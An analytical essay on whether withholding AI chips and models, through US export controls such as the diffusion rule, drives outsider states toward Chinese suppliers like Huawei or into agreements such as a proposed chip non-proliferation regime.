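# Does withholding AI chips and models drive states toward rival blocs instead of into agreements?

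## What is being withheld, from whom, and under what rules?

Technology denial means refusing, capping or withdrawing another state's access to a technology. In artificial intelligence, states mainly withhold advanced chips and the machines that make them and, to a lesser extent, the most capable models. The United States has restricted access to AI technology in this way since October 2022, first against China and then, in looser forms, against many other states. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would provide chips and models to states that accepted its obligations and deny them to states that stayed out. Critics answer that a state refused access can turn to other suppliers, at present chiefly Chinese firms such as Huawei.

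Denial is conditional if it ends once the other state accepts stated obligations, and unconditional if the state has no such way to end it. The argument is mostly about outsiders, such as Malaysia and Kenya. An outsider is a state that belongs to neither the group controlling the technology nor any agreement that group offers, and is not the group's main rival.

### The chips and the firms that make them

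An AI chip is designed to do one kind of arithmetic very fast, which makes it slower at general tasks than a general-purpose chip. *Why AI Chips Matter*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes several designs in this category, the best known being the graphics processing unit (GPU). Developers use AI chips both to train models on large bodies of data and to run the finished models when they answer questions or do other work, which is called inference. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips running together in a data centre, so a state that wants to develop such models at home needs chips in bulk.

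Very few firms can make AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, dominate design. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts the American share at 85 per cent and the Chinese share at 5. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells them. Much of the other factory equipment comes from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. Each of these firms has decades of know-how and very expensive plant, and each depends on the others, so a newcomer has to catch up at several stages at once.

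AI chips are also in short supply. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* that all three major makers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and that large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Processor wafers were less of a constraint in 2024 and 2025, when the four chip designers in Epoch's data used about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge capacity. While memory stays scarce, each chip sold to one buyer leaves fewer for the others, whatever the export rules.

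### How an American licence binds a sale between two other countries

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad or pass it on. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for AI chips.

If a distributor in Singapore sells a data centre in Abu Dhabi a chip that an American firm designed and TSMC made in Taiwan, the distributor may need an American licence, even though the chip never enters the United States. The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule. It gives BIS authority over a foreign-made item if certain American technology, software or equipment went into its production, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* adds that American parts inside a foreign product can also bring it under BIS's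 authority. Leading chip factories everywhere use American software and machines, so hardly any advanced AI chip falls outside the rule. A manufacturer that ignored it would risk penalties and losing its own access to American technology.

The rule dates from 1959. Until 2019 it covered military items and satellites and caused little controversy, according to *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law that criticises its later growth. American officials now apply it to Huawei, Nvidia's rival, as well. In May 2025 BIS warned American and foreign firms against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which it alleges violate US export controls, as the Foundation for Defense of Democracies reported in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025). An outsider that switches from Nvidia to Huawei may therefore still breach American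 rules. It is much less clear whether US officials would or could act against a foreign government's own data centre.

For years the rules had a large gap for remote access. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that before November 2026 the controls did not stop a data centre from giving customers remote access to chips it could not have shipped to their countries.

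### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips, and BIS gave the chips' military applications as the reason. The manufacturing restrictions depended on other governments, and the Netherlands and Japan coordinated their own controls on chipmaking equipment with the US.

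A year later, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another state under a US arms embargo. It also required licences for sales to a further group of countries, after reports that China and other countries of concern had obtained restricted chips through third countries. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists 22 states in that group, including all six Gulf monarchies, all five Central Asian republics, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan, Vietnam, Laos, Mongolia, Georgia and Moldova.

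BIS promised these 22 states a presumption of approval, while embargoed states faced a presumption of denial. In practice, approval was harder to get than this suggested, at least for the United Arab Emirates. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) describes months of negotiation before American officials granted licences there. By the end, G42, an Emirati technology company, had sold its holdings in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner. American officials had used a rule against smuggling to bargain, but the process was slow, and they looked for a standard procedure that could replace country-by-country talks.

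### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's answer came on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule, would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and then relaxed that requirement by country. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, gives the membership of its three tiers:

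- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 allies and partners, namely Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and eleven western European states. Chip sales to them stayed essentially free.
- **Tier 2:** every country not in another tier. India, Israel, Poland, the Gulf monarchies and most of Africa and Southeast Asia were here, under caps.
- **Tier 3:** Macau and the 22 states under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They remained effectively shut out.

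The cap on each middle-tier country was 790 million units of "total processing performance" from 2025 through 2027, as the Trade Compliance Resource Hub reported in *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). This measure combines the number of operations a chip performs each second with the length of the numbers it handles. The cap equaled about 50,000 of the best GPUs then on sale, at roughly 15,800 units each.

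A middle-tier buyer could get chips within or beyond that cap in several ways. The limits below come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Winter-Levy, and the law firm Steptoe.

| Route | Limit, in advanced GPUs | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 per buyer, outside the national cap | No licence; paperwork only |
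| Ordinary licences | About 50,000 for the whole country through 2027 | A successful licence application |
| Government arrangement | About 100,000 for the whole country | The government aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with the United States |
| "National validated end user" status | For one company, 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027, outside the national cap | Physical and cyber security commitments, and assurances against uses that violate human rights |
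| Hosting a cloud company from Tier 1 | Up to 7 per cent of that company's worldwide AI computing power, outside the national cap | The cloud company met the security rules |

A government that signed an arrangement gained 50,000 chips. A company could gain more than six times as many by meeting security standards, even if its government had not signed. The rule therefore gave a state with a strong national champion more reason to improve data-centre security than to align its policy with the United States. The larger allowance was also deliberately limited, which Steptoe reads as an attempt to keep middle-tier countries at least twelve months behind the capacity needed for the most advanced models.

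The rule also covered models. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights (the trained parameters) of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and BIS would have refused applications by default, with an exception for the 18 allies. According to Winter-Levy, no model had reached that threshold in January 2025. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt.

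BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set a compliance date of 15 May 2025 for its main duties and January 2026 for some of its security requirements. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no government was ever subject to its caps. The large literature on the rule therefore contains predictions by companies, officials and analysts about how states would respond, but no evidence of how states responded to binding limits.

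### Deals and licences since May 2025

FDD quoted BIS as saying that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised something simpler. The United States then returned to separate deals. Steptoe expected President Trump to announce large chip sales to G42 and the Saudi company Humain on a visit to the Gulf that same week.

The diffusion rule stayed on the books for eighteen months after Commerce decided not to enforce it. Earlier controls still applied to China, Russia and some Middle Eastern states, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule was a rule that Commerce should have submitted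 to Congress, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Later that month BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that Chinese-owned companies outside China still needed licences. BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule restored the country licence requirements of 2023 and added five more countries, most of them in Southeast Asia. It also kept the worldwide reach that the diffusion rule had given to the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

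Meanwhile, the US had loosened one restriction on China. On 15 January 2026, BIS began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Commerce Department also restricted access to finished models, in a June 2026 order covering those of the American developer Anthropic.

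### Three aims that one control can serve

Governments withhold chips for different reasons, and a control can achieve one aim but fail at another. The most consistent American aim has been to keep the technology from China. BIS stated this aim in 2022 and 2023, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to stop customers from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. For this purpose, a licence requirement on Kazakhstan works if no chips reach China through Kazakhstan. The Kazakh government's response hardly matters unless it helps to build up a Chinese supplier.

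Another aim is to keep computing power in the United States, so a data centre built in Texas instead of the Gulf counts as a success. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) describes the worry that data centres drift toward places with cheap power and generous incentives, where governments may not be reliable partners. Under the diffusion rule, an American cloud company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than a quarter outside Tier 1. In its fact sheet, the White House wrote of "keeping frontier training at home". The 2026 policy on sales to China reflects the same concern. It requires sellers to show that American buyers have enough supply, and limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

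Recruitment is different because it requires the outsider to agree. Examples include the offer to double a country's cap in return for a government arrangement and the bargain with G42. FDD proposed going further by letting customers buy freely once they adopted investment screening, matching export controls and other security measures. If a state is still excluded after years, recruitment has failed, because the state has borne the harm of exclusion without joining the agreement.

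Most controls so far have served the first two aims. Recruitment became an aim late, and mostly as a way to keep chips from China, since the obligations on offer concerned export controls, Huawei equipment and data-centre security. None of these rules made access depend on joining an international agreement about how states develop AI. Some limits also didn't depend on anything the host government did. Signing an arrangement raised a country's national cap but did not change the 7 per cent ceiling on what a foreign cloud company could build there. Resentment of such limits is weak evidence about how states would respond to an offer of access on conditions they could meet.

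### Four responses

An outsider facing denial can join the denying group, accepting its obligations in exchange for access. It can switch to a supplier outside the group's control. It can replace foreign technology with domestic production, known as indigenization. Or it can hedge, keeping working ties with both blocs so as not to depend on either. The choice depends largely on the state's outside option, the best result it can get without joining. In January 2025 that option looked poor to American officials, who told critics that China could not export AI chips in large numbers. Steptoe saw more room for self-reliance, and expected the European Union and others to speed up their own AI programmes if access came to depend on deals with Washington.

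States can mix these responses, and many need none of them. Winter-Levy points out that the diffusion rule would mainly have affected the few countries with the ambition and means to build very large data centres.

A state's choice of chip supplier does not determine which agreements it joins. A government can buy Nvidia chips without signing any agreement, or buy from Huawei and still accept international rules on AI. G42, an Emirati company, gave up Huawei equipment to get American chips. The terms that Winter-Levy reports bound the company but did not commit the Emirati state to any international agreement on AI.

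## When should refusal bring a state into an agreement, and when should it drive the state away?

Denying chips to a state can bring it into an agreement only if members get the chips and the state has no better way to get computing power. Supporters and critics of denial largely accept this, but they disagree about how good the alternatives are, how fast they are improving, and whether denial itself speeds up that improvement.

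### A non-proliferation agreement for chips

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has made the fullest case that refusal can bring states into an agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two linked institutions. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for the largest AI models, check that members met them, and help members share in the benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to comply, because its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties nuclear exports to international safeguards.

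To comply, a state would have to regulate its own developers. Under Belfield's outline, companies would first notify their government before a very large training run. Later they would have to submit risk assessments, protect their model weights, open their data centres to audit and perhaps wait for official approval before releasing a model. The agency would begin with light monitoring, such as comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and send inspectors only later. Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to reach its model agreement on inspections.

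The Secure Chips Agreement would come about in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and sellers record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that responsibility for a missing chip falls on its last recorded holder. Auditors check at random.
3. Manufacturers build security features into the chips. One would time a chip's reply to a signal to check that it is roughly where it should be. Another would slow or stop a chip unless an outside party kept renewing its permission to run.
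4. Members withhold the chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Only the fourth phase recruits anyone. The others would tighten existing export controls, and governments could complete them without deciding whether to go further.

Belfield expects governments that worry about dangerous AI to want other countries' developers under the same rules. Governments that regulate their own companies would also not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, that undercut them. A state with neither concern would still want the chips.

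Refusal works only on this last motive, and Belfield gives two reasons why it would be strong. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The chip industry is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Each dual-use item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively in the agreement.

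Belfield concedes three risks, the first of which is evasion. A state that is refused chips has reason to smuggle them, to find ways of training models with fewer of them, or to build its own supply chain. He replies that export controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is fairly small, and that self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". This is a good answer for China, which the controls already shut out, but a weaker one for Brazil or Switzerland, which would gain a motive for evasion that they now mostly lack.

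Resentment is another risk. Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty call it an unfair division between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. Belfield expects large chip importers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent a similar division. He offers no specific answer, but argues generally that the export controls already affect the whole world market and have enough support from both American parties to last.

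The agreement could also worsen relations with China. Belfield answers that the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would at least let it earn access by giving verifiable assurances. But he thinks the agency would probably begin as a group of US allies, so China could not earn access this way at first.

These replies all compare the agreement with the 2024 controls. The controls have lasted, as he expected, but they have not become steadily stricter. The United States abandoned the diffusion rule and now considers some sales of advanced chips to China case by case.

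### Predictions about the diffusion rule

The diffusion rule was the closest the United States came to a worldwide scheme of this kind, although it set no terms for how states develop AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended it as a way to "build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. The rule had some support from both parties. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead with it, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, praised the approach in an article he wrote with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

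Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the most detailed defence. Anthropic argued that Chinese buyers used shell companies in third countries to obtain chips, so only a worldwide licence requirement could stop them. It also wanted new data centres built in the United States, and expected that without the controls, cheap energy and foreign subsidies would draw them abroad. It argued that chips were so scarce that countries with AI ambitions would have to invest in American infrastructure and comply with American export controls to get them in bulk.

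Anthropic also proposed a form of conditional denial. Countries with good data-centre security and technology controls could move up a tier or obtain more chips. A country with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with Washington before it hosted more than 50,000 American chips. It would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling and Chinese remote access, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. Anthropic had a commercial interest in such controls. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that developers of closed models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, gain if controls hold back foreign challengers.

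The defenders' main answer to the fear of Chinese competition was that China had few chips to sell. Winter-Levy reports that Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Chinese firms were still stockpiling and smuggling Western chips for use at home. He thought American leverage might erode once China could manufacture advanced chips at scale.

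Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicted that the roughly 150 middle-tier countries would not accept becoming "computing backwaters". They would instead develop supply chains outside American jurisdiction and form closer technology ties with China. The article named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as able to make the necessary investment, but did not say how long the new supply chains would take to develop or where these countries would get chips in the meantime.

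Harithas accepted that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term and expected middle-tier governments to comply in public. But he feared a slower drift, in which they would buy all the American chips they could while investing in a "Third Way", a set of less powerful technologies good enough for most uses and independent of both Washington and Beijing. They might pool their computing resources, design chips for particular industries, or use RISC-V, an open standard for chip design that no government controls. He admitted that most of this work was at an early stage. He also warned that Chinese open-source models could become the default for countries frustrated by American licensing.

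Hmaidi and Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin took a similar view of the timing. In *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress*, they wrote that the rule would force middle-tier countries to choose sides and had caused bad feeling in many European capitals by splitting the European Union between two tiers. But they concluded that these countries would have to follow American rules until China or someone else could supply high-end chips.

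Rhodium Group found a flaw in the rule's design. The rule was based on the assumption that the United States could make the world dependent on American AI infrastructure before China had an alternative, but it also limited how much American cloud companies could build in middle-tier countries, which left demand for other suppliers to meet. Rhodium suggested watching for a sharp rise in Chinese investment in foreign data centres, especially in the middle tier. Huawei was already building data centres in the Middle East and North Africa in early 2025, but none had the hardware for AI.

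Most of these critics therefore predicted that refused states would comply at first and drift toward China later, at a speed that depended on Chinese supply. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before this prediction could be tested. The withdrawal also showed how hard American policy is to forecast. In February, Harithas had thought the administration more likely than not to embrace and expand the rule, and Hmaidi and Chang had also expected it to survive. Rhodium came closer, expecting a simpler system with more room for individual deals.

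### Nvidia's argument that refusal builds a competitor

Chip companies made the same prediction more bluntly. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule would mean "ceding strategic markets to our competitors". Nvidia called the rule a threat to innovation and growth worldwide, but its statement did not name Huawei or any other competitor.

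Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained how refusal could create a rival supplier. In May 2025 he said that a customer that can't buy from Nvidia will use the "second best" option, according to the German broadcaster DW. Those sales help pay for the rival's next chip, and engineers who learn to use its products write software for them, so the rival can offer the next customer something better. Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a 'failure'* (2025) quotes Huang as saying the controls had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support to accelerate their development". According to DW, Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from nearly 95 per cent when President Biden took office to 50 per cent by May 2025.

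Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Fortune (2025) reported in May that the company expected to lose $10.5 billion of revenue in the first half of 2025 because of new limits on the H20, a chip it sold in China. Huang could still be right, but the fall in market share is weak evidence for his argument, because Nvidia would have lost share once it could not sell its best chips in China, even if no Chinese chip had improved.

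Huang's evidence also comes from the main target of the controls. China has an enormous home market and a government determined to replace foreign technology, and American rules gave it no way to earn access. Malaysia and Kenya lack China's market and resources. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) presents Huang's remarks as an attack on the diffusion rule, but he was describing the effect of refusing China. According to Rhodium, American policymakers had already accepted that effect and hoped to confine Chinese suppliers to their home market. Huang's argument applies to outsiders only if China has chips left over to export.

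### When joining is worth it

A simple inequality can express both sides' reasoning. Take a state that the denying group refuses but would admit on stated terms. It joins if

*qA* − *C* > max(*R* − *P*, *H*)

- *A* is the value of access to the group's chips and models.
- *q* is the chance that the group honours its promise of access.
- *C* is the cost of the obligations, such as inspections or removing Chinese equipment.
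- *R* is the value of what the rival supplier can provide.
- *P* is the penalty for using it, such as American sanctions or lost trade.
- *H* is the value of what the state could produce at home.

The left side is what the state can expect from joining, and the right side is its outside option, the better of buying from the rival and building its own. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real state, so the numbers below are illustrative. The basic case has *A* = 100, *q* = 0.9, *C* = 30, *R* = 40, *P* = 10 and *H* = 20.

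| Situation | Value of joining | Best alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 90 − 30 = 60 | 40 − 10 = 30 | Joins |
| Less reliable promise (*q* = 0.6) | 60 − 30 = 30 | 30 | Indifferent |
| Better rival (*R* = 75) | 60 | 75 − 10 = 65 | Changes supplier |
| No denial | 60 | 100, by buying the chips without obligations | Has no need to join |
| Unconditional denial | Nothing on offer | 30 | Buys from the rival |

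The last two rows show why recruiting a state requires both refusing it access and offering access in return for joining. A state that can buy chips freely might still join because it fears dangerous AI, but it doesn't need to join to get chips. If a state can't earn access, it has no agreement open to it, and even a rival with little to offer is better than going without.

In the basic case, the state joins as long as *R* stays below 70, or *C* below 60, or *q* above 0.6. Raising the penalty *P* from 10 to 20 cuts the value of the rival's chips from 30 to 20, but raising it further changes nothing because the state would build its own chips instead.

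Belfield in effect argues that *A* is high and that *R* and *H* will stay low for years. Harithas lists three conditions for the diffusion rule to have held, and they closely match the inequality. Compliance had to be less burdensome than switching, alternative technologies had to stay too inefficient to be even middling substitutes, and China's AI industry had to develop more slowly than the United States expected.

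Some of these values change even if policy doesn't. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after its first demonstration, as hardware and algorithms improve. More actors then find the capability worth acquiring, and export controls delay them only for a limited time. He is writing about keeping dangerous capabilities from untrustworthy actors, but falling costs would also raise *H* for an ordinary outsider. *A* can rise too, because the best chips keep improving. Anthropic expected that by 2027 countries limited to older chips might pay ten times as much to train a model. Whether refusal becomes less effective depends on which side of the inequality grows faster.

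The promise of access, *q*, gets less attention than Chinese chip production, but in this example a drop in *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 removes the reason to join. A government considering an American offer in 2025 would have seen Washington announce the diffusion rule in January and abandon it in May. Belfield's third phase could add to the doubt. A chip that stops working without renewed permission is less useful to a smuggler, but it also lets the supplier withdraw access after the buyer has paid and accepted the obligations.

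A state that could return to the rival if the group broke its promise would risk less by joining. Its expected value from joining would be *qA* + (1 − *q*)(*R* − *P*) − *C*, or 42 when *q* is 0.6, well above the alternative of 30. Terms that require a state to strip out the rival's equipment make returning harder, which keeps the state away from China but also makes a doubtful promise more difficult to accept.

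The inequality assumes that an outsider gets nothing without joining. The diffusion rule was milder, since a middle-tier country could have had about 50,000 advanced chips without signing an arrangement. A country planning to use 10,000 would have had no use for the extra allowance that came with signing, so any obligation would have been reason enough not to sign. The rule could therefore have attracted only states that planned to use more than about 50,000 chips.

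A group can also increase what members gain. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes that democracies speed up approval of each other's AI infrastructure projects, do safety and security research together, and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. The United States hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, while Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major ones in public operation. Such states could gain a good deal from joining, without anyone threatening them. But the paper proposes membership for democracies, so the Gulf monarchies presumably could not join.

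### Status, hedging and a rival that improves

States also care about how others treat them. Harithas wrote that "you were never going to win anyway" is very different from "you are not allowed to try". He expected wealthy middle-tier countries to resent a public ranking that kept them a generation behind however much they invested. In the basic case, joining beats the alternative by 30, so a government that rated the humiliation of joining at more than 30 would stay out. China can encourage this resentment. Its foreign ministry said the diffusion rule aimed to deprive developing countries of their right to technological advancement, according to Fortune's January report. But anger at an announcement is common, and it is weak evidence of what a government will do once it needs the chips. Hmaidi and Chang described the resentment in Europe and still expected the Europeans to comply.

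The inequality also assumes that the state chooses one option, while many governments would prefer to hedge. In 2026 Brookings advised middle powers such as Europe and Japan to build independent capacity and, where interests converge, to work within American-led initiatives like Pax Silica, a partnership on technology supply chains. If an agreement lets members keep buying from China, better Chinese chips no longer draw them out of it, but it also no longer keeps them from using Chinese technology. Such terms could in principle work for Belfield's agency, whose safeguards concern how a state develops AI, but not for an American deal meant to exclude Huawei.

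The rival's supply may also grow as other states buy from it. Suppose that each new foreign customer raises *R* by 5. After six customers, *R* has risen from 40 to 70, and the state in the basic case is indifferent. After seven, it prefers the rival, though nothing in its own situation has changed. This is Huang's argument applied to outsiders, and it implies that refusing a few small markets may do little harm, while refusing many at once could make the policy fail everywhere. The argument depends on the rival having chips to sell, because a supplier that can't meet demand at home gains nothing from more foreign customers.

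Early sales last because switching is expensive. Britain's 2020 decision to ban Huawei equipment from its 5G networks cost $650 million and will take seven years to carry out, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Harithas expected countries that built on American cloud services to find it harder each year to leave too, since they would have to move their data, rebuild applications and retrain staff. Dependence on either Chinese or American technology would therefore give the United States a reason to act early. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute produced from a June 2026 workshop, describes the United States' chance to shape the spread of AI as narrow and probably diminishing.

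### What research on sanctions adds

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, argued that when economic coercion succeeds, it should usually do so at the threat stage, before anyone imposes sanctions. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede as soon as it hears the threat, so the sanctions that take effect fall mainly on governments that have already decided to resist. He argued that the many political scientists who considered sanctions ineffective had therefore been looking at the wrong cases. His statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported his argument.

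Successful technology denial may be just as hard to see. If a government drops a Huawei contract before applying for American chips, there is no refusal to record. States that remain under denial for years are disproportionately those that found the offer too poor or the alternative too good. Studying only them would make refusal look less effective than it is.

Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, found that a government makes fewer concessions if it expects frequent conflict with the state applying the pressure, because it has to worry about future disputes too. States are also readier to use sanctions against such opponents, so they tend to apply pressure where it achieves least. Poland or the United Arab Emirates should therefore concede more readily than China. But friendly states can change their expectations. Harithas thought that American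 economic pressure on close allies such as Canada would lead other governments to reconsider their long-term dependence on American technology, whatever the terms for chips.

Other suppliers can defeat the pressure altogether. Early's *Busted Sanctions* examined more than 60 years of American sanctions and found that they failed mainly because third states traded with the target or gave it aid. Some of these states act for profit and others for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did when it gave Cuba massive aid (*Introduction for Busted Sanctions*). China could have either motive for supplying an outsider. If its motive is political, it may sell chips at a loss or lend the buyer the money, and *R* will be higher than the quality of the chips would suggest.

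A sanctioning state's allies can also undermine its sanctions. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* studied 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that close allies were more likely than other states to undercut sanctions through trade. These are Cold War cases and mostly concern ordinary goods, which many countries can supply, while advanced chips have far fewer sources. Still, Belfield's agreement needs five governments to hold firm, and allied governments have already disagreed over controls on China. The Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, but as of early 2025 they had refused to stop their companies from servicing machines already in Chinese factories, according to Rhodium. The companies said Chinese engineers would take over the work if they stopped.

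Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that global networks often run through a few central points, and that a state with legal authority over one can watch what passes through it or cut others off. Their main example of a cut-off is the exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it use this position. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States such a law for chips. Farrell and Newman also expect states that feel exposed to look for ways around the central point, so each use of it risks weakening it.

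### How to tell whether denial caused a change

A refused state that buys from Huawei may have done so for other reasons. Showing that the refusal changed its course requires knowing what it was doing before. For instance, the data centres that Huawei was building in the Middle East and North Africa before 2025 cannot have been a response to the diffusion rule. It also matters whether the state had tried to buy what it was refused. A government that needed a few hundred chips could have ordered them under that rule without a licence.

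Other explanations may then account for the same purchase. Chinese products may be cheaper, American companies may never have made an offer, or a Chinese bank may have paid for the project. Chinese state lending has supported exports in other industries. The Foundation for American Innovation cites 81 billion yuan in loans from the Export-Import Bank of China to three Chinese firms in green technology. Each explanation should leave different evidence:

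| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Denial | The state sought American technology, changed its plans after a refusal or a new limit, and moved further than similar states that kept their access |
| Price | The state chose the Chinese product although it could buy the American one |
| Neglect | No American company or agency made a serious offer |
| Chinese finance | A loan or grant came with the Chinese supplier, or the project would not have gone ahead without it |

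More than one explanation can be true at once. A limit on American chips may drive a customer away only because Chinese finance makes the alternative affordable. In that case, a better American loan might keep the customer without any change to export controls.

Showing that refusal drove a state away from an agreement requires evidence that the state turned down an offer of membership or abandoned a commitment after the refusal. Showing that refusal brought a state in requires evidence that, in return for access, it accepted obligations it had previously resisted. This includes governments that accepted terms under threat, before any refusal took effect. A contract with Huawei or Nvidia is not enough to support either claim.

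## Have the controls on China created a supplier that others can turn to?

Huawei says it now sells more AI chips in China than Nvidia does, but it can't make enough for its Chinese customers. American controls contributed to both. They removed Huawei's strongest competitor from its home market and kept advanced machines and memory from the factories that supply it. Buyers outside China who want an alternative to Nvidia can turn to Huawei only if it has chips left over.

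### From lost access to guaranteed customers

China had been trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. The government began its largest programme in 2014 and 2015 and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The government wanted domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of China's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached only about 30 per cent. They fell short in large part because they lacked customers. Chinese companies could buy better chips abroad, and officials could not persuade them to switch.

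The controls gave these companies their own reason to switch. Any company that relied on Nvidia had to plan for Washington to block further shipments, so Chinese suppliers won customers they had not gained through years of official pressure. The change is clearest in chipmaking equipment, where Chinese firms held 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls. CSIS found that their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

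Officials then made the new demand harder to reverse. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly ordered telecom operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese makers, according to *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the controls. The government also launched a third national chip fund in May 2024, with $47.5 billion. The fund invested in Chinese equipment makers and in SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips.

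Software was a separate obstacle. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

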